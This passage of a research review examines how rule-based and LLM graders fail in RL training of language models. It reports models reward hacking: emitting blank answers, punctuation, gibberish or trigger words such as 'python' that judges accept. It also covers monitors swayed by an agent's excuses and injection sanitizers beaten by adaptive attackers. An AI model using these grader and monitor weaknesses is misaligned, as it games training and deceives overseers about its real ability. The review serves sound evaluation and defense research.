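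The other 57% of the gain remained after paraphrasing, although the model had barely improved at mathematics. Paraphrasing removed the rewarded style but left the elaborate, wrong reasoning. The result also comes from one small reward model. Rewording ordinary solutions changed their scores by only about 0.02 on average, which suggests that the large drop wasn't just a side effect of rewording. However, Tiwari and colleagues measured this on a larger version of the reward model.

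When trained with a second reward model, the language model learned to write only a sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. It received the maximum reward and got no answers right. Paraphrasing couldn't fix this because the reworded sentence would still contain no solution. The same is true of the blank answers that some LLM judges accept.

A paraphraser can also introduce errors. A capable model may correct a mistake while rewording a solution, so the grader would see a right answer instead of the original wrong one. When Tiwari and colleagues built their set of reworded solutions, they had GPT-4o check that the mathematical operations and results were unchanged, and people inspected cases where the score changed a lot. A grader that paraphrased every answer would need a similar check. They applied the paraphrase only after training, but a model trained on scores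 for paraphrased answers might learn to exploit whatever rewording leaves unchanged.

Rewording might also help monitors that accept an agent's excuses, but Ben-Levi and colleagues didn't try it. It would probably work better against a confident tone than against a false claim, because a faithful paraphrase repeats the claim. For example, if a code comment describes an attacker's server as an approved backup, the paraphrase will too. Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent avoids some of this problem by leaving out the agent's messages.

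Researchers first used paraphrase to protect models from their inputs. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had one model reword a user's prompt before another answered it. Many attacks at the time relied on odd strings of characters found by automated search, and rewording tended to break them. It also altered harmless prompts, which could make the answers worse. An attack in ordinary prose is more likely to survive rewording. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a sanitizer that rewrites tool results, and adaptive attackers got past it too.

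### Text translated from a model's internal activity

Some monitors read text that the agent didn't write. Anthropic has tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and it runs monitors based on them in production, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). An agent may find it harder to put a persuasive excuse into such a translation than into a code comment. But the translation can be wrong, and a monitor that reads only the words has no original text to compare them with. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defense.

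## Measurements on fixed outputs: strict and lenient graders

Unlike a monitor that reads a summary, a grader usually receives a model's whole output, but it may use only a small part, such as the number at the end of a page of reasoning. To measure how well graders find and judge that number, researchers collect one set of outputs and run several graders on it, so any difference in the scores comes from the graders.

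### Extract, normalize, compare

A rule-based grader works in three steps. Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and the model finishes with "Final answer: 0.50 metres."

1. *Extract.* The grader looks for a marker, here the words "Final answer", and copies what follows.
2. *Normalize.* It removes the full stop and the unit, which leaves 0.50.
3. *Compare.* It converts both answers to numbers, finds them equal and accepts.

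Each step can be strict or lenient. A strict extractor gives no credit if the marker is missing, while a lenient one searches the rest of the text for something that resembles an answer. A strict normalizer leaves "metres" in place. A strict comparison rejects "0.50" because its characters differ from "1/2", and a very lenient one might accept 0.5001 as well. Leniency can be harmless in one step but let wrong answers through in another, so an overall label such as "lenient grader" is incomplete unless it specifies which steps are lenient.

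### What strictness costs

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran a rule-based grader on outputs from 36 open models on 15 tasks. They asked every model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. They treated a large language model's labels as the true verdicts, and these agreed with human labels in 97.5% of 3,212 annotations checked.

Llama-3 70B broke the format in over 60% of its mathematics outputs and Qwen-3 32B in around 20%, but mid-sized and large models often had almost no format failures on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the difference between the rule-based score and the true score, in percentage points, and which step caused it.

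| Model and task | Total difference | From extraction | From comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, questions about a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B, multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Gemma-3 27B followed the format on the passage questions but still lost 28.7 points. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute such losses largely to wordy answers, which follow the format but share too few words with a short reference answer.

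Strict grading changes the order of models on a leaderboard because it lowers some scores more than others. On multiple choice, it didn't lower Gemma-3 27B's score, but it lowered Qwen-3 32B's by almost 24 points, moving that model down about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models. The resulting ranking reflects formatting habits as much as knowledge.

Replacing the rules with a language model helps only if the model is good enough. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the rules agreed with the true labels 88.1% of the time. A Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed 50.2% of the time, and one with 14 billion agreed 98.6% of the time. A small text classifier that the researchers trained on about a million labelled answers reached 98.5% with a fraction of the compute. These figures are for models' ordinary attempts to answer the questions.

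### Softening the extractor

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, faced the same problem with multiple-choice questions in 91 languages. They told each model to put its letter inside an answer tag and at first gave no credit to responses without a well-formed tag. After examining the models' responses, they added fallbacks. The softened extractor tries the strict tag first, then the first letter from A to D inside a tag that also contains other text. If there is no tag, it looks for a letter on its own, then a letter at the start followed by punctuation and text, then an explicit phrase such as "the answer is B". Anything else scores zero.

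They calculated both scores and charted the share of each model's responses that each stage caught, so a reader can see which models depend on lenient grading. They concede that scoring a formatted answer mixes knowledge with the ability to follow instructions, but they defend some strictness because a model that can't follow a simple instruction is often of little practical use. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that formatting matters but would measure it separately. Publishing two scores partly satisfies both groups.

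The fallbacks can extract an answer from a response that doesn't give one. Going by the published description, a response that begins "A, C and D all look plausible" would count as A. With four options this is a small risk, because the extractor always picks one letter without using the reference answer, so a model gains no more from a muddled response than from guessing. Leniency is a much greater risk when it depends on the reference answer. If a grader accepted any response *containing* the right letter, a model could always pass by listing all four.

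Extractors also change during a project. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) reports that the parser was extended during the main run to read ratios and whole numbers with grouped digits. A later uniform rescoring of all 804 outputs changed no labels. In a separate test, the grader accepted 247 of 248 correctly written answers. The one it rejected wrote 25/2 times π with a slash and brackets, which a careless reader could take for 25 divided by 2π. For 155 of the 201 problems, however, the only form tested was the reference answer. Because the test contained only correct answers, it also couldn't show whether the grader accepts wrong ones.

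### An audit of four configurations

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested graders for wrong rejections and wrong acceptances without needing anyone to label the answers. Xin rewrote correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a space at the end, so any grader that rejected the result was provably wrong. Rewrites that do change the meaning, such as adding 1 to the answer, exposed wrong acceptances in the same way. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four grader configurations.

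| Grader | Equivalent rewrites accepted | No verdict because of an error | Answers off by one accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | 0% | none |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 12.7% | all if the reference is 10,000 or more, none below |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 0% | none |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 0% | none |

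Math-Verify is an open-source library that reads LaTeX in its default setting. Its two settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs graded under both. A paper that reports using Math-Verify without naming the setting therefore omits a detail that could change its results substantially.

Each acceptance rate covers only the forms that its grader is supposed to handle, so the four graders were tested on overlapping but different sets of rewrites. About 40% of the answers were synthetic, because sets and intervals are rare in real benchmarks. Without the synthetic answers, the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%. The cascade (88.3%) also moves slightly ahead of the string normalizer (87.8%), although Xin describes the order as unchanged.

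Xin found that spaces and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of such failures in Math-Verify's default setting, whereas earlier reports had blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. The main causes were a full stop or a line break at the end of the answer. A grader can delete these without confusing a right answer with a wrong one, so rejecting answers because of them has no security benefit.

The cascade accepted every equivalent rewrite on which it returned a verdict, but it crashed on others, including every set and every unreduced fraction. If a training system treats a crash as a wrong answer, the model loses the reward just as it would after a rejection. Crashes can also make a grader look safer than it is, because a grader that crashed on every wrong answer would have a wrong-acceptance rate of zero. Xin therefore reports separately how often each grader returned a verdict.

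### A tolerance that grows with the number

The cascade's wrong acceptances come from its second stage. It first looks for an exact match, then compares the answers as numbers, and finally uses algebra software. The numerical stage allows a relative error of one part in 10,000. For an answer *a* and a reference *r*, it accepts if

|*a* − *r*| ≤ 0.0001 × |*r*|.

Some tolerance is sensible here, because a model that writes 3.1416 for π deserves credit. But the permitted error grows with the reference answer. If the right answer is 500, the grader allows an error of 0.05, which excludes every wrong whole number. At 10,000 it allows an error of 1, so 10,001 passes, and at 2,000,000 it allows an error of 200. If the question asks how many arrangements of some objects are possible, any answer other than the exact count is wrong, even if it falls within the tolerance.

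Across the test, the cascade accepted 16.0% of the answers that were off by one. That figure mostly reflects the test's share of large numbers (206 of 1,287). The rate would have been zero on a set of small numbers and 100% on a set of large ones. A simple fix would be to require an exact match when the reference is a whole number and keep the tolerance for decimals.

The string normalizer accepted the most equivalent rewrites in the full test and none of the answers that were off by one. A grader can therefore accept different ways of writing an answer without accepting different values. This result doesn't rule out other errors, because a normalizer that deleted decimal points, as in the earlier example with 1500 and 15.00, would also reject answers that were off by one but still accept some badly wrong ones.

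### A looser pattern for reading verdicts

With an LLM judge, the extraction problem returns one step later, in reading the verdict. Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, compared a strict and a loosened pattern for this job. Their system grades answers that a model has written with the help of retrieved documents. A language model splits the answer and the reference into single statements, and a judge gives them one of three labels:

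- TP, for a statement in the answer that the reference supports;
- FP, for a statement in the answer that the reference doesn't support;
- FN, for a statement in the reference that the answer leaves out.

Code then counts the labels and calculates the score as TP ÷ (TP + FN). Unsupported extra statements don't lower this score.

The strict pattern for a supported statement matches only "VERDICT: TP". Judges didn't always use this exact format, so the researchers tried a second pattern that allows any text between the keyword and the label. It also matches verdicts such as "VERDICT: probably TP".

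Suppose a judge writes "VERDICT: FP, not TP". This is an invented example, but a judge that explains itself could easily produce it.

| Pattern | Matches the FP label? | Matches the TP label? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | yes | no |
| Loosened | yes | yes |

The loosened pattern counts one statement under two opposite labels. If the reference contains two statements, and the answer gets one right, omits the other and adds a false one, the correct score is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. But if the false statement receives the invented verdict, the code counts two TPs and the score rises to 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%.

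The loosened pattern, as printed, also doesn't require the label to be a separate word. "VERDICT: FP, since the reference never mentions HTTP" would count as a TP because "HTTP" ends in "TP". Someone could raise their score without controlling the judge, just by putting words in the answer that the judge was likely to repeat after its verdict.

On ordinary answers, the loosened pattern usually worked better. It brought correctness scores closer to human judgments for all four judges that Ispas and colleagues tested, raising the rank correlation for Llama-3 70B from 0.49 to 0.64. In a separate test, the judges had to identify which of two answers was faithful to its source. The loosened pattern lowered Gemma-2 9B's success rate from 92% to 82%, counting ties as failures, while the other three judges did as well as before or slightly better.

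A strict output format did not always help. The researchers also had the judge sort the labelled statements into lists under a fixed JSON format. With Llama-3 70B, the correlation fell to 0.41, lower than with either pattern. Sorting adds a generation step, in which the model may put a statement in the wrong list and still produce valid JSON. Loosening the pattern only a little would probably be safer. The code could allow a short list of decorations, such as asterisks, between the keyword and the label, require the label to be a whole word, and treat a verdict that matches two labels as invalid.

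### Judges that accept empty answers

In all these cases, the judge may decide correctly and the code may misread its decision, but LLM judges also make bad decisions. The survey *Checking the Checkers* cites a comparison on 500 mathematics problems in which a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. The LLM grader had higher rates of both errors, rejecting 16.2% of right answers and accepting 33.6% of wrong ones (the false-positive rate given earlier). The survey also describes a stricter model-based grader, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

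In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a cruder weakness after one of their training runs collapsed. The model had stopped answering questions and wrote only short opening phrases, but its judge marked about 90% of them correct.

The judge received the question, the reference answer and the response, and had only to state whether the response's final answer matched the reference. The standard instructions told it to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete. To test how common the weakness was, the researchers wrote ten responses that contained no answer, so every yes from the judge was a wrong acceptance. Four consisted of a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six were short phrases that announce a solution without giving one, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers paired each response with 18,252 questions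 from five datasets, two on general subjects and three on mathematics: school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder school problems (MATH) and competition problems (AIME).

| Judge | Average wrong acceptance | Range of averages across the five datasets | Worst single response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6% | 66.2–89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 51.4–87.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 3.6–21.5% | 53.6% |
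| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 3.9–22.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude-4 | 12.4% | 0.7–28.2% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 4.6–14.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 0.4–17.6% | 37.3% |

The study's abstract correctly names GPT-o1 and Claude-4 among the affected models, but their average rates were far below those of the large open models. Low averages can also hide high rates on particular datasets or responses. Claude-4 accepted fewer than 5% of the empty responses on three datasets, but 25.6% on MATH and 28.2% on AIME. On MATH, it accepted a blank space alone 57.7% of the time. General-Verifier, a model trained for grading, had a low average but accepted one of these responses 87.0% of the time on AIME.

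Bigger judges weren't reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest had the lowest rate of wrong acceptance, but its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's barely more than chance would predict, so it was useless as a judge. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters offered the best balance, and the largest ones were much easier to fool. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model tends to solve the problem itself and then compare the reference with its own solution instead of with the response. They had occasionally seen Claude-4 do this.

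### What failed and what helped

The researchers first had the judge reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, with erratic results. Qwen2.5-7B's average false acceptance rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%, and its rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Llama-3 8B's rate on AIME fell from 82.0% to about 8%. The researchers introduced the reasoning and the voting together, so it isn't clear which was responsible.

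Voting by itself reinforces whatever a judge does most of the time. If a judge accepts an empty response with probability 0.3, and its five attempts are independent, a majority accepts it with probability 0.16. Voting raises a probability of 0.7 to 0.84. It would probably make the judges that were easiest to fool even easier to fool.

Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked much better. This fits the suspicion that large models solve the problem themselves, which they can't do without the question. With Qwen2.5-72B, wrong acceptances fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions. Judges often need the question to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, so Zhao and colleagues recommend the change mainly for mathematics.

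They also trained repaired judges, called Master-RMs, on 160,000 graded responses from an earlier project and 20,000 new ones. Each new response was only the first sentence of a model's solution. They labelled all of these as wrong because such sentences usually just restate the task. None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case. The 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.8% on average and 5.4% in the worst case.

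The truncated answers explain only part of the improvement. The earlier project had trained a judge from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the original 160,000 examples alone, and that judge accepted 1.1% of the empty responses, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. Ordinary training, along with a different prompt, had already removed most of the problem. The truncated answers mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

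The repair made the judge stricter about empty responses, but there was little sign that it also rejected more correct answers, including unusual ones. On VerifyBench, a public test of graders, the smaller repaired judge scored 94.5%, compared with 95.0% for the judge trained without truncated answers. On the harder version of the test, it scored 84.4%, compared with 82.5%. Its agreement with human graders was almost unchanged.

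VerifyBench also shows that ordinary accuracy predicts this weakness poorly. Llama-3 70B scored 92.5% on it but accepted four out of five empty responses in the other test, so someone choosing a judge by accuracy would not have seen the problem.

### Why fixed outputs may understate the risk

A test on fixed outputs can prove that a grader makes a certain error and help locate the step responsible, but it is much less informative about how often the error will occur in use. Xin points out that real models don't produce all the rewrites equally often, so an acceptance rate of 53.8% doesn't mean that a model would lose almost half its marks. Still, *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 real responses that rule-based graders had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct.

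An average is also a poor guide to the score an optimizer can reach. Suppose a model can solve 30% of the AIME problems and its judge marks genuine attempts perfectly. Honest answers then score 30%. With Claude-4 as the judge, a blank space, the best of the ten responses, would have scored 56.2%, almost twice as much. The average over all ten is only 28.2%, which wrongly suggests that honest answers score higher.

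Responses other than these ten can also pass. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to three of theirs and tried six of the matches on GPT-4o. One passed 50.0% of the time on GSM8K, and a filter that blocked only the ten known responses would have missed it.

*Checking the Checkers* describes a more systematic search by later researchers, who looked for tokens that a judge was itself likely to produce. These tokens raised wrong acceptance above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The survey treats this as an upper bound, because more realistic versions reached 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma. Hardening the judges against the discovered tokens helped, but a fresh search still found tokens that passed between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Those judges were trained differently from the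 Master-RMs, so the figures don't carry over directly. Still, a near-zero rate on known responses is probably weak evidence about new ones.

The judges in *One Token* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models now outperform them. Their rates show how large the weakness can be in a judge that otherwise grades well, but they can't replace a test of a current model.

A grader can also catch fewer errors as the model it grades improves. *Checking the Checkers* describes a grader without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% as the model producing them grew stronger, presumably because the model's mistakes became more convincing. According to the survey, nobody has directly measured how much fixed tests understate the grader errors that a model finds during training.

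Fixed tests can also overstate the danger, since a model can't benefit from a grading error it never triggers. Almost any model can produce a blank space, but to benefit from the cascade's tolerance, a model has to come within 0.01% of the right answer, and by then it has probably solved most of the problem.

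## Training experiments: what models learn from lenient graders

Testing a grader on fixed outputs covers only the mistakes somebody thought to include. During training, the model writes new outputs at every step, and each update makes the ones that scored well more likely. The model may therefore find errors in the grader that a fixed test missed.

### How verdicts become training

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a grader can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. In GRPO, a widely used version, one step works as follows:

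1. The model writes several answers to the same question, say eight.
2. The grader gives each answer a score of 1 or 0.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This gives each answer's *advantage*.
4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

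If two of the eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is +2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

A wrong acceptance affects training most when the model can't solve the question. If seven honest attempts fail and the grader accepts a blank eighth answer, the blank answer gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

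### A grader that scored well and trained badly

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested mathematics graders on fixed answers and then used the graders to train models. They treated GPT-4o's labels as correct after checking a sample against two human annotators.

On the fixed answers, three common rule-based graders had a *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right, of about 99% or more. Their *recall*, the share of right answers that the grader accepts, was lower. The simplest grader had an average recall of 86%, and the other two reached 92–93%. On general science questions, recall ranged from 35% to 58%.

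Recall also fell as the models writing the answers got stronger. Stronger models solve harder questions, and the answers to those questions can be written in more ways. For example, one grader rejected a correct angle in degrees because the reference answer was in radians.

Huang and colleagues then built *hybrid graders*, in which a language model rechecks answers that the rules reject. The model can only overturn rejections, so a hybrid is always at least as lenient as its rules. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 41.0% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. The table shows its best average after training, along with each grader's results on fixed answers from the same training dataset.

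| Grader | Precision | Recall | Model's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0% |
| Rules, then an off-the-shelf model | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3% |
| Rules, then a fine-tuned version of that model | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6% |
| Rules, then General-Verifier | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0% |

The off-the-shelf model raised accuracy by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%. More training with the rules alone didn't close the gap.

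The researchers then fine-tuned the off-the-shelf model on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 training steps with this grader, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the model being trained fell steeply. That model had learned to submit a single punctuation character or a long run of gibberish. On a second mathematics dataset, the model trained with this grader scored 55.5%, compared with 58.7% when trained with the rules alone. On general science, the model finished at 35.9%, slightly below its score before training.

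Nothing in the fixed results predicted this. The hybrid that failed had almost the same precision and recall as the one that gave the best result. The fixed answers were genuine attempts at the questions, so a grader could score well on them however it graded gibberish.

Fine-tuning a grader doesn't always lead to reward hacking. General-Verifier is also fine-tuned, and it outperformed rule-based grading on all three training datasets with no sign of reward hacking. However, Zhao and colleagues found that it can accept empty answers.

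Even a test with deliberate attacks predicted the training results poorly. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of attack on 471 questions. Answers consisting of an empty symbol fooled the off-the-shelf grader 23.6% of the time and its fine-tuned version 29.5% of the time, yet only the fine-tuned version failed in training. The researchers suspect that the model in training was too weak to find the off-the-shelf grader's flaws. But the same model learned to exploit the fine-tuned grader with a single character, so weakness can't be the full explanation, and chance may have played a part.

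### Graders that return only a label

Most of these model-based graders are *generative*, meaning they write out some reasoning before the verdict, while *discriminative* graders output the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues tested two discriminative graders from the xVerify family, and none of the six main kinds of attack succeeded more than 1.1% of the time.

They then trained a model with the larger xVerify grader as the second stage of a hybrid. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts. The model scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.4% for the off-the-shelf hybrid. They report only this benchmark for the run, so it isn't clear whether the grader was also better on average.

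Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. A discriminative grader writes no reasoning for an attacker to influence, and training it to separate right answers from wrong ones may teach it to ignore style. The second seems at least as important, because the judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test also gave only a verdict, and many still accepted blank answers.

A judge that gives binary verdicts can also fail in training. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, who repeated the same training with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. On MATH, 5 of the 10 runs collapsed. In most of those five, the model settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps. A similar training collapse prompted Zhao and colleagues' study.

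If half of all runs collapse, a single successful run is weak evidence that a grader is safe. This also applies to the xVerify result. Li and colleagues later fine-tuned their judge on texts that had fooled it. The judge's wrong acceptances fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets.

### What J predicts

Precision and recall don't directly measure how strongly a grader favours right answers over wrong ones during training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use an older statistic called Youden's index for this:

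J = 1 − (wrong-acceptance rate) − (wrong-rejection rate)

The average reward is 1 minus the wrong-rejection rate for a right answer and equals the wrong-acceptance rate for a wrong one. J is the difference between these two averages. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so this difference drives learning.

For the two graders that *Checking the Checkers* compares on MATH-500, the 500 mathematics problems mentioned earlier, J works out as follows:

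| Grader | Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection | Average reward, right answer | Average reward, wrong answer | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 0 | 0.896 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.502 |

If *p* is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, Rad and colleagues derive the speed at which *p* falls as

η × (J ÷ σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

where η is the size of each update and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. A positive J means that the model improves, a J of zero that it drifts, and a negative J that it gets worse. As a rough rule, the number of steps needed is proportional to 1 ÷ J. The language-model grader would then take about 1.8 times as many steps as the rules to reach the same accuracy. This is only approximate, because σ also depends on the error rates.

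To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly changed some of the grader's verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training. The table shows its average result over five runs in each setting.

| J | Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
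| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results follow the predicted order. The two settings with a J of 0.3 also suggest that wrong acceptances do more damage than wrong rejections, even when both are random.

The theory also predicts that a noisy grader with a positive J only delays learning, so a model trained long enough should reach the same final accuracy. These runs stopped after 1,410 updates, which is too early to confirm that. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on two smaller Qwen models and found that the accuracy gap persisted even with much more computing power. But the paper used the extra computing power to generate more answers per question, which may not have the same effect as training for more steps.

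The theory has an exception for training with a *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. With this penalty, the final accuracy depends on J, so random errors lower it permanently.

To compensate for random errors, the method in *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often the grader gives a 0 that should be a 1, or a 1 that should be a 0, then adjusts the training signal. According to *Checking the Checkers*, this method improved mathematics results by up to 6.7 points with real reward models. Nobody has tested it against an error that a model can learn to trigger.

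### Errors a model can trigger

J treats all wrong answers as if they had the same chance of acceptance. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. A *random* error depends only on whether the answer is right, so the model can't affect it. A *systematic* error depends on some feature of the question or answer, such as a word or a format, and a model may learn to produce or avoid that feature.

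They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with a perfect grader, and then added one type of error at a time. The table shows how often each trained model got a new problem right on a single attempt.

| Error in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
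| Rejects right answers that use a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors did limited damage, although rejecting half of the right answers lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points. With "Certainly", accuracy rose but plateaued well below the normal result, and with "python" it collapsed. The pattern was the same across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

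J can't explain why Qwen's accuracy fell from about 20.6% to 0.6% with the "python" grader. That grader never rejected a right answer, so even if it had accepted every wrong one, J would have been zero and the theory would have predicted no change.

The two words had different effects because the models answered differently with each one. They put "Certainly" at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly, but with "python" they wrote something resembling a program and made up its output.

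To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a *conditional advantage*. They take all the outputs that contain a trigger, calculate each one's advantage using the perfect grader, and average the results. A positive figure means that outputs with the trigger are better than usual. They then trained OLMo with 51 three-word triggers, one at a time, including these four:

| Trigger | Share of outputs containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
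|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two triggers have almost the same conditional advantage but opposite results. "Reason step by" was common enough for the model to exploit, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer, so training on right answers suppressed it before the model used it often. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare.

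The same flaw can therefore ruin one model's training and barely affect another's. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" in this task, so it trained almost as well with the flawed grader as with a perfect one.

Conditional advantage is hard to use as a warning, because calculating it requires a perfect grader and a list of possible triggers. A developer could estimate it with a more expensive grader on a small sample, but only for triggers that somebody has thought of.

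### When a trigger doesn't always work

Egashira and colleagues also made "python" work only some of the time. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. When it worked half the time, neither model exploited it, and training was close to normal. This was probably because honest answers soon earned more, since both models solved about 90% of the problems when trained with a perfect grader.

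This suggests a defense that requires less grading than checking everything twice. If an accurate second grader checked a random half of the accepted answers, the "python" trigger would also work only half the time. The researchers tested something similar by using the perfect grader on some training steps and the flawed one on the rest. Using the perfect grader on one step in ten was enough to make the models improve late instead of plateauing, but preventing collapse required using it on one step in two. The models mostly kept writing the trigger but learned to combine it with right answers.

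### Near misses in training

The 10% tolerance in the earlier table shows how much a grader's error rate can change. By about step 50, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer, because the models had learned to give answers within the tolerance. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, and learning stalled.

Egashira and colleagues next cut the tolerated range in half, so the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, so it would have looked better in a comparison of initial error rates or of J, but it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. It probably taught the models to aim consistently too high or too low.

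Very small tolerances can also cause trouble. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could already get close to the right answers before training, and its accuracy collapsed at every tolerance tested except the smallest, one part in 10,000, where it plateaued. The three-stage cascade that Xin audited allows the same relative error. In decimal arithmetic, the last digits are much of the problem, so a model can get that close with much of the problem unsolved. The tolerance seems harmless when a model has to solve most of a problem to get that close.

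### Lenient tests that did little harm

Real graders often make errors that a model can't learn to exploit with a general strategy. Zhang (2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) studied programming tests that accept the same wrong programs every time. According to *Checking the Checkers*, these tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. Wrong acceptances did not increase over 800 training steps.

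These errors are systematic, but each is tied to a particular exercise. A wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise probably won't pass the next, whereas a blank answer can pass on many questions. Zhang checked 16 sample programs per exercise in advance and could predict from them where the tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the problem.

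### What strict grading costs

Wrong rejections usually do less harm than wrong acceptances because a model still has to be right to earn a reward. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues had their grader reject every answer in English. It rejected almost every right answer at first, so J was close to zero, yet both models eventually improved. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Models can therefore game a strict rule too, and doing so may make them less useful to English speakers.

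*Checking the Checkers* reports that ordinary rejections by rule-based graders still slow early learning and lower final accuracy. In one comparison, a model reached 51.82% when trained with a rule-based grader and 54.46% when TinyV, a small language model, gave a second opinion on rejected answers. TinyV added only 6% to the time per step, but its developers didn't report how often it accepted wrong answers. In the general science experiment by Huang and colleagues, training with rules alone gave 41.4%, and combining them with General-Verifier gave 45.0%.

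Graders can reject correct answers most often on the questions from which a model has most to learn. *Checking the Checkers* cites a model-based grader, working without reference answers, that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If a grader rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't learn that subject.

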